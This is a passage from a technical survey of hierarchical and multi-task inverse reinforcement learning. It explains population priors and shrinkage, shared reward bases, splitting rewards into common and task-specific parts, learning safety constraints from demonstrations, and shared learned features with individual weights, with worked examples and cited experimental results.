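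A policy is ε-optimal for a reward if its value from every starting state is less than ε below the best achievable value. The user specifies a belief about ε, such as an exponential distribution, which makes small shortfalls more likely than large ones. For a given ε, the prior is uniform over the rewards for which the policy is ε-optimal, unless the user has reason to weight some more than others. Averaging over ε gives the belief about the reward.

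For example, a desire for clear worktops, for quiet or for speed could explain how an owner clears the kitchen. The inferred policy is optimal for clear worktops, falls short by 1 for quiet and falls short by 2 for speed. Under an exponential prior with rate 1, ε is below 1 with probability 0.63, between 1 and 2 with probability 0.23, and above 2 with probability 0.14. Only clear worktops qualifies in the lowest range. Clear worktops and quiet split the middle range's probability equally, and all three explanations split the highest range's probability equally. The total probabilities are 0.79 for clear worktops, 0.16 for quiet and 0.05 for speed.

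Constant rewards are a problem here too. If the candidates include one, it always qualifies, and no other reward can be more probable. The weighting of the candidates therefore has to disfavor constant rewards.

The sampling algorithm draws N candidate rewards. Then, K times, it draws a population from the hyperprior and, for each demonstration, a policy from the posterior given that demonstration. It calculates the shortfall of every sampled policy under every candidate reward, sorts the shortfalls and applies the calculation above. The demonstrations guide the policy samples from the start, and in simulations on single tasks with long demonstrations this version needed far fewer samples than the simple reward-policy algorithm. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) later used the same order for groups of interacting agents, inferring a distribution over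 policies and then one over each agent's own reward and degree of altruism.

However, the algorithm in the 2011 paper draws populations from the hyperprior without reweighting them by how well they explain the whole set of demonstrations. The result for one demonstrator therefore depends on that demonstrator's behaviour alone. Sharing information between demonstrators would require a further weighting step, like step 4 of the reward-policy algorithm.

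Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a bound on the sampling error for this approach. If the set of candidate rewards is finite and every reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated values is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K).

With γ = 0.95, no value can exceed 20. The bound is 6.1 with 100 sampled policies and 0.7 with 10,000. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples can be from its expectation. The inequality is applied to one state at a time, but the theorem gives the result for the worst state. A bound that covers all states at once needs an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The theorem does not extend directly to infinite sets of rewards. It also covers only the error from using K samples in place of the exact posterior, which may itself be far from what the demonstrator wants.

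### How far to trust one person's data

In a Gaussian model, a short formula describes how the population affects an individual estimate. Consider a single reward weight, such as the value an owner places on quiet, and treat each demonstration as a noisy measurement of it. Let m be the population mean, τ² the variance between people, σ² the noise variance of one demonstration, and x̄ the average of one person's n demonstrations. The most probable value θ balances the pull of the population against the pull of the data:

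(θ − m)/τ² = n(x̄ − θ)/σ².

Solving for θ gives

θ = m + w(x̄ − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

The pull towards m is called shrinkage. In this example, the population mean is 0, the between-person variance is 1, the noise variance is 4 and the personal average is 3. The table's last three columns give the mean squared error across the whole population for three methods.

| Demonstrations | w | Estimate | Error, separate fits | Error, one reward for all | Error, partial pooling |
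|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |

After one demonstration, a personal average of 3 is more likely to reflect noise than an extreme taste for quiet, so the estimate stays near 0. After sixteen, noise is an unlikely explanation, and the estimate moves most of the way to 3. Partial pooling has the lowest average error across people in every row, but its error is higher than that average for someone whose true value is 3. Unlike ELIRL's sparsity penalty, the population's influence on the estimate weakens as demonstrations accumulate.

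Behaviour does not measure reward weights directly, but ELIRL's quadratic approximation leads to the same formula for whole vectors. If α is the estimate from one person's data alone, H the curvature of the average loss at α, and Σ the population covariance, the combined estimate is

(Σ⁻¹ + nH)⁻¹ (Σ⁻¹m + nHα).

The person's own behaviour dominates the estimate where H is large. If the demonstrations never involve glasses, for example, H is zero for glasses and the estimate comes from the population. This estimate can still differ from the population average. If people who are fussy about plates also tend to be fussy about glasses, Σ includes that correlation, so evidence about plates shifts the estimate for glasses.

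### Learning how much people differ

The example took the between-person variance as given. In practice the learner has to infer it from the spread of the personal averages, which combines real differences with noise:

variance of the personal averages = τ² + σ²/n.

With four demonstrations per person and a noise variance of 4, noise contributes 1 to the variance of the per-person averages. If the averages have a variance of 2, the estimate of τ² is the remaining 1. If their variance is only 1, noise can explain all of it, and the estimate is zero.

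Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data*, use a general version of this calculation called empirical Bayes. Their system learns when to send people suggestions for physical activity. It measures the reward directly, as steps walked in the next half hour, so it does not need IRL. Each person's weights are a population value plus a personal deviation, and the system periodically resets the variance of the deviations to the value that makes all the data so far most probable. Tomkins and colleagues show that as this variance approaches zero, everyone's estimate approaches the completely pooled one, and as it grows without limit, the estimates approach separate fits. They chose to learn the variance because a poor guess about it continues to affect how much the system pools, whereas the effect of a poor initial guess about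 the population mean fades as data come in.

The variance τ² is hard to estimate from few people. In the Gaussian example with four demonstrations per person, the true τ² is 1 and the right value of w is 0.5. The estimate of τ² is zero about half the time with two people and about a quarter of the time with five. When the estimate is zero, the learner treats people as identical, however different they are. With fifty people an estimate of zero is very rare, but 95 per cent of the estimates still give values of w spread between 0.22 and 0.65.

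Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf keep a distribution over populations rather than a single estimate, so a sample of five people doesn't rule out that they differ. The result then depends more on the hyperprior. *Rapid Visuomotor Responses Reflect Value-Based Decisions* partially pools people's attitudes to reward, probability and risk, and gives the variance between people a half-Cauchy prior, a common choice that favours small values but leaves very large ones plausible. This choice largely determines how much the model pools when there are only a handful of people, but it hardly matters when there are hundreds.

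Estimating correlations between concerns requires even more people, because a full covariance matrix for d features contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers. That is 210 for 20 features and 23,653 for the 217 features in the grid world of Mendez and colleagues.

### A shared basis as a population

The shared basis of ELIRL is one way to reduce this number. Write a person's reward as θ = m + Ls, where the columns of L are the components, and suppose that the coefficients s are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1. The average reward in the population is then m, and the covariance is

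E[(Ls)(Ls)ᵀ] = L E[ssᵀ] Lᵀ = LLᵀ,

because E[ssᵀ] is the identity matrix. A shared basis with Gaussian coefficients is therefore a hierarchical prior with mean m and covariance LLᵀ. Five components for 217 features take 1,085 numbers instead of 23,653.

The earlier example of a single component, with weight 1 on plates put away and −5 on glasses broken, gives

LLᵀ = [ 1, −5 ; −5, 25 ].

The weights on tidy plates and broken glasses have variances of 1 and 25, and their correlation is −1. With m at zero, anyone who values tidy plates at 2 must value a broken glass at −10. This population therefore cannot include the owner with plastic glasses, which is why ELIRL did so badly with that owner. Adding a component for plates alone raises the variance of the plates weight to 2 and changes the correlation to about −0.71. For an owner who values plates at 2, the expected weight on breakages is now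 −5, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so an owner who doesn't mind breakages is unusual but possible.

In practice, the two views differ mainly in how they treat rewards outside the basis. With fewer components than features, LLᵀ gives zero variance in some directions, so no amount of evidence can move the estimate in those directions. A full covariance matrix only makes unusual rewards improbable, and enough demonstrations can overcome that. A model can combine the two by adding a small independent variance for each feature to LLᵀ, as in factor analysis. This adds only 217 parameters and no longer rules out any reward.

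ELIRL also differs from the Gaussian model in using a Laplace prior on the coefficients, which can remove small ones. A Gaussian prior only shrinks them. The Laplace prior also favours some choices of components over others, whereas in the Gaussian model rotating the components leaves LLᵀ unchanged, so every rotation describes the same population. ELIRL has no population mean, so it predicts a reward of zero for a new owner with no demonstrations, while a hierarchical model predicts the average owner's reward. ELIRL keeps a single best estimate for each task, while a Bayesian learner keeps a range of possible rewards and can use it to decide when to ask the owner for more information.

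### Populations made up of types

A Gaussian population has one centre, so if half of all owners love the radio and half hate it, the fitted mean is near indifference, which describes none of them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior under which people fall into an unknown number of types and everyone of the same type has the same reward. The sampler reassigns each demonstration in turn. The probability that a demonstration joins an existing type is proportional to the size of that type times the likelihood of the demonstration under that type's reward. The probability that it starts a new type is proportional to a concentration parameter times its likelihood under a newly drawn reward. If the concentration parameter is 5 and twenty people are already assigned, the prior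 probability that the next person starts a new type is 5 in 25.

Katupilla and Lakshminath tested the method on two kinds of simulated expert in a grid of 100 cells. One kind sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and the other did the reverse. The sampler sorted all twenty demonstrations correctly but was much less accurate at recovering the rewards. With weight vectors scaled to length one, the average distance between a true reward and the nearest recovered one was 1.355, close to the 1.414 between two vectors at right angles. A single reward fitted to all the demonstrations was closer, at 1.194.

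With three types of expert, the agreement between true and inferred types fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One grid had no blue objects, so experts who liked blue and disliked red only avoided red, and their paths overlapped with those of another type. Running the two-type problem on eight processors made it 4.8 times faster but reduced the agreement from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor adjusted its own copy of the rewards, and the program then treated slightly different copies of one type as separate types. Katupilla and Lakshminath regard this as an engineering fault with a known remedy.

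### What such models have inferred about people and animals

Studies of real behaviour seldom have all the parts of the 2011 model. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) comes closest in its treatment of the population. It uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Every answer is a choice between two outcomes, so the model compares two linear rewards and involves no planning. Each respondent has 18 weights on features such as age, sex and crossing on a red light. These weights are drawn from a Gaussian population whose mean and covariance the model learns. Kim and colleagues interpret the mean as the norm of the group. They expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnancy highly too, and the covariance lets evidence about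 one weight inform the estimate of the other.

Kim and colleagues took 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents. They fitted models to the first eight answers from groups of 4 to 128 people and predicted the remaining five. The hierarchical model became more accurate as the number of respondents grew. A model with individual weights but no population level did not improve, because it estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone. The inferred weights were also consistent with response times, which were not used to fit them. Among 1,727 American respondents, answers took longer on average when the model put the probability of swerving close to one half.

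In social neuroscience, *Individual differences in social information gathering revealed through Bayesian hierarchical models* (Pearson, Watson and colleagues, 2013) similarly treats each subject as a draw from a population that supplies the prior for that subject's choices.

Some work with robots uses a simpler form of population prior. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a robot makes recommendations and a person accepts or rejects them. The robot uses Bayesian IRL to update its belief about how much weight the person gives to health, with the remaining weight going to saving time. The researchers first ran the algorithm on data from earlier participants and averaged the results into one distribution for the general population. The robot started with this distribution for every new participant in one experiment and with a uniform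 belief in another.

A model can also learn an agent's preferences separately from how well the agent pursues them. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) simulates the expectations that infants form when they watch someone reach for objects. Each agent has its own preferences and efficiency, much like the reward and inverse temperature in the 2011 model. The model can infer which object an agent prefers from a few trials and apply that inference to later trials with the same agent.

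In research on animals, "hierarchical" often has a different meaning. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) uses the word for inferring several intentions within one mouse, which may switch between them as it explores a maze. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) uses it in the same way and notes that such models are hard to fit, because every guess about the hidden intentions requires solving a complete IRL problem.

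Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, place a hierarchical prior on the weights of a single cost function shared by all the guppies in a tank. They found that the fish valued moving with the group more than heading for shelter. Using one cost function for all the fish is complete pooling, so the model cannot show whether some guppies are bolder than others. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses 159 recordings of mice exploring freely and finds that, across all the mice together, the inferred rewards correlate with dopamine levels.

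Research on human movement comes closer to individual rewards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, recorded 25 people crossing a virtual room while following a path, collecting targets and avoiding obstacles. They gave each of these three tasks its own reward r and discount factor γ, so that an object d steps away is worth rγᵈ. The fitted model predicted people's routes with high accuracy. Each person crossed the room only sixteen times, four times under each of four instructions, so a population prior could make a visible difference.

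In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) fit a model to each person separately. Their subjects threw bean bags at a target, slid a virtual puck or reproduced a force. Someone who keeps falling short of the target may dislike overshooting, or may believe that targets are usually nearer than they are. These explanations are hard to tell apart, and data from more people doing the same task would have the same ambiguity. In simulations, Straub and colleagues largely removed it by testing the same person with both a clear and a blurred target, because blur changes the influence of beliefs but not of preferences.

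### Inference for larger problems

The main obstacle to hierarchical IRL has been computing time. Standard samplers solve a planning problem for every reward they consider, and modeling a population multiplies the number of rewards. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a tutorial review, says of partial pooling in general that it stabilizes estimates from small samples but typically requires a lot of computation.

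Straub and colleagues speed up planning by training a neural network, which takes about ten minutes to learn the best action for a wide range of costs, beliefs and noise levels. The sampler then uses the network instead of solving each decision problem from scratch, and draws 20,000 posterior samples for one person's 60 trials in about ten seconds.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work backwards from values to rewards. Finding the optimal values for a given reward requires planning, but the reverse takes one step:

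R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′)].

The method's neural network outputs a mean and standard deviation for each Q* value, and the correlations between them. Training makes the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. On 100 random grids, the method's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier fast method. It also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels. The method handles one demonstrator with a fixed prior over rewards, and a hierarchical version would have to replace that prior with a learned population distribution.

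Arruda and colleagues address the population side. They infer the parameters η of a population from J groups of data by combining what each group would imply alone:

P(η | all data) ∝ P(η)^(1−J) × Πⱼ P(η | data from group j).

Each factor in the product includes the prior once, so the product includes it J times, and the first term removes the extra copies. A neural network can therefore learn from one simulated group at a time, without a simulation of the whole population. Small errors in each factor add up over thousands of groups, so Arruda and colleagues had to modify the sampling to keep it stable. With these changes, they fitted more than 750,000 parameters for over 250,000 groups in a microscopy problem.

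They have not applied the method to IRL, but it needs only a simulator that turns parameters into data. An IRL model can serve as one by drawing a reward, planning with it and recording the resulting behaviour. Simulating each person would require solving one planning problem, or far less computation in tasks simple enough for a trained network like that of Straub and colleagues.

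## One common part and a remainder for each task

A population model has to learn from data that the owner's dislike of broken glass hardly varies between household tasks. A simpler model assumes this from the start:

rₜ = c + dₜ,

where c is the same in every task and dₜ is the remainder that belongs to task t. In terms of a shared basis, c is a component whose coefficient is always 1. Unlike a component in ELIRL, it can't drop out of a task.

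Much of what people want from a helper does not depend on the job. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a friend who makes toast or washes up in someone's kitchen. The host would be surprised if the friend broke some plates, even though nobody had mentioned them. Such concerns are hard to specify and easy to forget, and a robot should respect them even in tasks that nobody has demonstrated. The goal of a task is usually easier to write down. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, argue that a vision system can check whether a robot has finished a chore, while a reward for moving safely, handling delicate objects, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors has to cover a wide variety of cases. If they are right, the owner can state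 a new goal and the robot can add c to it without a demonstration.

The same equation fits several people doing one job, where c is the goal of the job and the remainder is each person's style. For example, all tennis players want to win the point, but some rush to the net and others wait for their opponent to make a mistake.

### Why the split is not unique

Suppose the robot knows the owner's exact reward in two tasks. Each reward has two weights, the first for each broken glass and the second for having the radio on. The weights are (−5, 3) for cooking and (−5, −1) for clearing up late at night. Here are two ways to split them.

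| Common part | Remainder for cooking | Remainder for clearing up |
|---|---|---|
| (−5, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| (−5, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, −1) |

Both rows add up to the same two rewards, so no behaviour in either task can favour one row over the other. Infinitely many other splits fit equally well, because adding any vector to c and subtracting it from every remainder leaves all the rewards unchanged. Even a common part of (0, 0) fits, with the dislike of broken glass repeated in each remainder. More tasks don't resolve the ambiguity, since every new task brings a new remainder. Each single reward is also ambiguous, and a shared basis has an ambiguity similar to that of the split.

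The choice of split makes no difference in the two old tasks, but it matters in a third. If the owner asks the robot to water the plants and says nothing else, the first split makes the robot turn the radio on, and the second makes it indifferent to the radio. Every method therefore needs an assumption that selects one split.

### Repeated IRL

The simplest assumption is that the learner already knows the remainders. If cooking adds 3 for the radio and clearing up subtracts 1, the common part must be (−5, 0). *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies this case. In each task, a person acts optimally for θ* + R, where R is the known task reward and θ* is an unknown preference that stays the same across tasks. For an automated car, R might reward parallel parking, and θ* would include not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

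Amin and colleagues prove that, across all possible tasks, the only remaining ambiguity is a harmless constant added to every state's reward. Suppose two candidates, θ and θ′, differ by more than a constant, and consider a task with R = −θ′. If θ′ is correct, the total reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. If θ is correct, some state has a lower total reward than another, and a person in the worse state will move to the better one if they can. The learner can therefore fix the reward of one reference state at 0 and look for the other values, which lie between −1 and 1.

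If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find all these values by binary search. It builds a world in which each state offers two actions: stay there forever, or move to the reference state and remain there. The person stays in state s if θ*(s) + R(s) is positive. The first task sets R to zero, so the person's choice shows the sign of θ*(s). If the person stays, θ*(s) is between 0 and 1, and the next task sets R(s) to −0.5 to find out which half contains it. Each task halves the range for every state at once. After ten tasks, the midpoints of the ranges are within 0.001 of the true values, however many states there are. In general, an accuracy of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) tasks. A household robot has far less freedom to choose its tasks, since nobody can rebuild a kitchen for each one. The method also requires the person to show what they would do from every state.

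In the second setting, nature chooses the tasks, possibly in the least helpful order. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and the person accepts it if its value is within ε of the best. Otherwise the robot has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the right policy. The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes. The robot cannot be sure of identifying θ*, because nature may repeat one task forever, but in that case it can copy the first demonstration.

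The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the remaining candidates for θ* and acts on its centre, θ̂. Let x* and x be the discounted time that the person's policy and the robot's policy spend in each state. After a mistake, two inequalities hold:

(θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because the robot's policy was worse by more than ε;

(θ̂ + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because the robot's policy was the best one under θ̂.

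Subtracting the second from the first gives

(θ* − θ̂)·(x* − x) > ε.

The task reward cancels, so a mistake in any task is evidence about θ* alone. The true θ* lies on one side of a plane through the centre, and the algorithm discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknown values, each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). The volume cannot shrink for ever, because no cut removes a candidate within ε/2 of the truth. Comparing the starting volume with the smallest possible one gives a limit of

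2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For 20 unknown values and ε = 0.1, that is about 4,400, too many for any owner to tolerate, although the figure is for the worst case.

Any algorithm can be forced to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, which is lower than the bound above by roughly a factor of d. To show this, Amin and colleagues construct an opponent that asks about one value at a time and sets R so that the two options look equally good given everything the robot has learned. Any robot then errs about half the time. The opponent goes through all d values, halving the range of each, and then starts again.

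Both bounds assume that a demonstration reveals a whole policy. People usually show single trajectories, and a trajectory from the start of the task may never reach the state where the robot went wrong. The trajectory version of the algorithm therefore has the person take over at that state, and it averages a batch of these corrections before each cut. This raises the bound by a factor of order 1/ε².

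### Weaker knowledge of the task reward

Knowing R exactly includes knowing how it compares with everything else the person cares about. In *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) consider it unrealistic to assume a robot knows this. A robot may know what counts as finishing a meal but not how much the user will put up with to finish it. They also doubt that a user will correct every error. Their model is θ + kᵢRᵢ, with the weight kᵢ unknown, and the robot learns only by watching.

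The unknown weights can make the lasting preference ambiguous again. If the known reward is (0, 1) in both kitchen tasks, then weights of 5 and 1 with a lasting preference of (−5, −2) fit exactly as well as weights of 6 and 2 with (−5, −3). Two tasks whose known rewards point in different directions remove this ambiguity. Woodworth and colleagues tested the method with real users during robot-led exercise breaks designed to prevent strain injuries. Its predictions of some aspects of behaviour improved with more data, and the estimates settled after a few rounds.

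Glazer and colleagues again assume the task rewards are known, but use neural networks instead of a table of states. They use adversarial IRL, in which one network learns a policy and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the expert's. Each task has its own policy. The discriminator's score contains the known task reward plus a single network f that all tasks share, so f, which they call the common-sense reward, has to account for whatever the task rewards don't explain.

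The tests used a simulated robot arm with two hidden common-sense rewards, one for moving at a certain speed and one for taking actions of a certain size. With demonstrations of a single task, the policy trained alongside the learned reward f moved at the right speed. But a new agent trained from scratch on f did not, even in the same task, and f had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true reward. Adversarial IRL only requires f to guide one policy at each moment of training, so the final f isn't guaranteed to work for training a new agent.

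Variety in the demonstrations made the difference. When Glazer and colleagues varied only the target within one task, such as the position of a drawer, new agents reached 82 to 93 per cent of the intended speed on new targets but only 20 to 50 per cent in other tasks. They then trained on six tasks with five targets each and tested on an unseen task:

| Agent in the unseen task | Speed | Success |
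|---|---|---|
| True common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% |
| Learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% |
| Adversarial IRL without the split | 0.11 | 67.5% |

The correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88. The last agent did worst, even though it was the only one with demonstrations of the test task. The results for action size followed the same pattern. However, both hidden rewards were very simple and did not depend on the surroundings. A rule such as "close the cupboard doors" would be a harder test.

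### Choosing the smallest remainders

When nobody knows R, a method can prefer the split that leaves the least in the remainders. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, justify this by a claim about people. They argue that a demonstrator has an inherent reward for each state and changes it as little as possible to suit the task. Each task's reward rᵢ comes from a distribution around a baseline r_b, and the algorithm fits all of them together:

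minimise Σᵢ [ misfit of rᵢ to the demonstrations of task i + D(rᵢ, r_b) ],

where D penalises the difference between the two rewards.

The split depends on the form of D. In the kitchen example, squared differences add up to 8 for the common part (−5, 1) and to 10 for (−5, 0), so a squared penalty selects (−5, 1), the average. The Huber loss is half the square for differences up to 1 and grows linearly after that. It totals 3 for both splits, so it doesn't favor either. The Huber loss has an advantage when most tasks agree. If ten tasks each add a reward of 10 at a different destination, then nine of them add nothing at any one destination. A squared penalty still puts 1 into the common part there, as if the person always liked the place a little, while the Huber loss puts in only 0.11.

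Li and Burdick simulated nearly this situation, with paths to different goals over hilly ground, where the part of the reward that depended on the ground was common to all tasks in a world. Over ten random worlds, sharing this part across tasks made the learned rewards considerably more accurate. The Huber loss did best on average, and a penalty based on entropy did very badly. They also applied the method to people with spinal cord injuries, who leaned in instructed directions while sitting on a force sensor. Correlations between the learned and ideal rewards ran from −0.39 to 0.50, and 41 of the 100 were negative. The method may have failed, or the patients may have been unable to move as instructed, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

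Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, apply the same principle to many people and one task. The reward for style i is

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ,

where R₀ is the shared task reward, Sᵢ is the style reward and αᵢ is a fixed weight. Separate neural networks represent R₀ and each Sᵢ. The method trains them by adversarial IRL, with a discriminator and a policy for each style, and adds a penalty on the size of Sᵢ. Distillation usually means training one network to reproduce the output of another. An earlier form of the method did this, learning a complete reward for each style and pulling it towards R₀, but the transfer was slow. In the final form every demonstration updates R₀ directly, and Sᵢ takes up what R₀ cannot explain. The assumption is that experts put the task before their style.

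Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with 20 styles of balancing and on a one-legged robot that could hop or crawl. The learned task reward correlated with the true one at 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the robot, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for ordinary adversarial IRL. For the pendulum styles, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.64 when adversarial IRL learned each style separately. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043, one-tailed). The simulation favoured the method because the researchers created the styles by adding a diversity reward to the task reward, which is the form the model assumes.

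Ten people also guided a robot arm through table tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each of three strokes, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90 per cent. The true rewards are unknown here, but the learned task reward gave successful returns an average of 1.48, compared with 1.28 for recordings altered to look like failures. The method needs a label for the style of each demonstration. It also puts any habit that all the demonstrators share into the task reward, so if everyone who teaches the robot is right-handed, the task reward will favour using the right hand. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* builds on this split between task and style, adding a new style only when a mixture of the old ones fails.

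### A common part that sets limits

Some shared concerns are limits, which a shared penalty may be unable to express. Suppose a household allows noisy machines on at most half of all evenings. A noisy evening is worth 3 in one task and 1 in another, so in both tasks the best plan is to use the full allowance. If a penalty replaces the limit, stopping at half is optimal only when the penalty exactly cancels the gain, which requires a penalty of 3 in the first task and 1 in the second. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, that even with known task rewards, there may be no single penalty that makes every demonstrator's behaviour optimal.

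Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by sharing the constraint and letting its weight vary from task to task. They assume known task rewards and look for high-reward behaviour that the experts could have chosen but did not. Their algorithm is a game with two alternating moves:

1. For each task, find the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint.
2. Choose the constraint that penalises these policies most, compared with the experts' policies.

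With only one task, the second move tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. Experts performing several tasks visit more places, and each visit shows that the place is allowed.

Recovering the constraint exactly would require as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, with every policy reaching the constraint's limit. A grid of 100 cells with four moves would require 400. Kim and colleagues consider this unnecessary, because a robot only needs the constraint to be right in the states its rewards will lead it to. They prove that if tasks are drawn independently from one distribution and the true constraint is among the candidates, then with enough tasks, the learned policies will be nearly as safe and as rewarding as the experts', on average over new tasks. The number of tasks required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Because the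 guarantee is an average, the robot could still be unsafe in a rare task.

Their main experiment put a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. Experts demonstrated ten tasks. The joint method matched the experts' reward and rate of violations after one round, and with more rounds it approximately recovered the maze. A network trained on only one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them by average or maximum also failed. Mangin and Oudeyer had found the same with components extracted from separately fitted rewards.

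An earlier method, from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), also used known task costs. It samples trajectories with a lower task cost than the demonstrated one, infers that they must be unsafe, and solves an integer program to find a forbidden region that would make all of them unsafe. In tests with one task, Kim and colleagues recovered a position limit with an error of 0.000, compared with 0.311 for an adapted version of this method. They had to replace its original sampling step because it is infeasible over a thousand time steps.

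The learned constraint may also forbid more than the rule it is meant to capture. A driver who avoids hitting trees also avoids every position and speed from which a crash is inevitable, so the driver behaves identically whether the rule forbids hitting trees or entering those states. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal version of the method recovers the larger set of forbidden states. In simulations with about 200 tasks, the learned forbidden region around the same obstacle was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one.

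The region therefore depends on the machine as well as on what people want. A constraint learned from a very agile robot works for a slower one, but a constraint learned from the slower robot makes the agile one keep more distance than it needs. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from several machines and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. *ILCL* (2025) extends the method to rules about the order of events and applies them in new, randomly generated environments. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the learned constraint to build functions that keep a controller within safe states.

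All these methods need the task rewards. The method of Lindner and colleagues does not, because it doesn't try to split each reward into a common part and a remainder. It describes each demonstration by its expected feature totals, such as time spent speeding or close to other cars. If every cost is a weighted sum of these totals, a mixture of two safe policies is also safe. The method therefore accepts any policy whose totals are a mixture of the demonstrated ones, and no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

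In a driving simulation, the method learned from left and right turns at a junction and then drove straight on. It stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. When its optimiser found no acceptable policy, it stopped before the junction. A version of IRL that learned a separate reward for each demonstration plus a shared penalty produced unsafe policies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that treating all unseen behaviour as unsafe may lead to very poor performance in new tasks, and Kim and colleagues make the same criticism. Lindner and colleagues prove that this loss of performance disappears as demonstrations accumulate, but only if new tasks resemble those that produced the demonstrations.

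*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) proposes a way to learn both parts. It assumes a small number of expert types, each with its own preference weights, and one set of forbidden states for everyone. The algorithm alternates between estimating which type produced each demonstration and updating the weights. It also adds forbidden states one at a time, choosing those that make the data most probable from among the states no expert visited. It therefore attributes shared avoidance to a prohibition, rather than to the experts' preferences, when that improves the fit, but a state may also be unvisited because no type had a reason to go there.

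## Shared features with individual weights

A common part gives a concern the same weight for everyone, but people who agree that something matters often disagree about how much. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that brings its owner coffee. When it carries a favourite mug, the owner wants the mug close to the table in case it slips. When steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's cameras, the owner wants the mug well above the table to avoid collisions. The owner wants a full mug kept away from the laptop, but would rather have an espresso next to the laptop to leave the rest of the table free. The same two features, distance to the table and distance to the laptop, can describe all these preferences if their weights change.

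The difficult part of learning such a reward is the same for everybody. It takes a lot of data to work out from camera images how close a mug is to a laptop, or from a text how patronising it sounds. How much a particular person cares about each feature is a single number, its weight. A learner can therefore learn the features from everyone's data, freeze them, and fit only the weights to each new person. If people agree on what matters, the frozen features can express the new person's reward, and a few dozen choices may be enough to find it. The person only has to compare behaviours, which helps because, as Barreto and colleagues point out, people often can't say why they prefer one behaviour to another.

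### From components to learned features

This model is closely related to the shared basis. ELIRL writes a task's weights as θ = Ls, so its reward is

r(x) = θ·x = (Ls)·x = s·(Lᵀx).

The list Lᵀx has one entry for each component and is the same for every task. The component with weight 1 on plates put away and −5 on glasses broken becomes a feature equal to the number of plates minus five times the number of glasses. ELIRL therefore already learns shared features, but each is a weighted sum of features that somebody supplied.

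A neural network can replace Lᵀ. The reward becomes

r(x) = w·φ(x),

where φ(x) is the list of features that the network computes and w holds one person's weights. Now x can be an image or a page of text. The features can also capture interactions that somebody would have to build into ELIRL's features by hand. A network that receives what fell, and where, can learn one feature for rubbish dropped in the bin and another for plates dropped on the floor.

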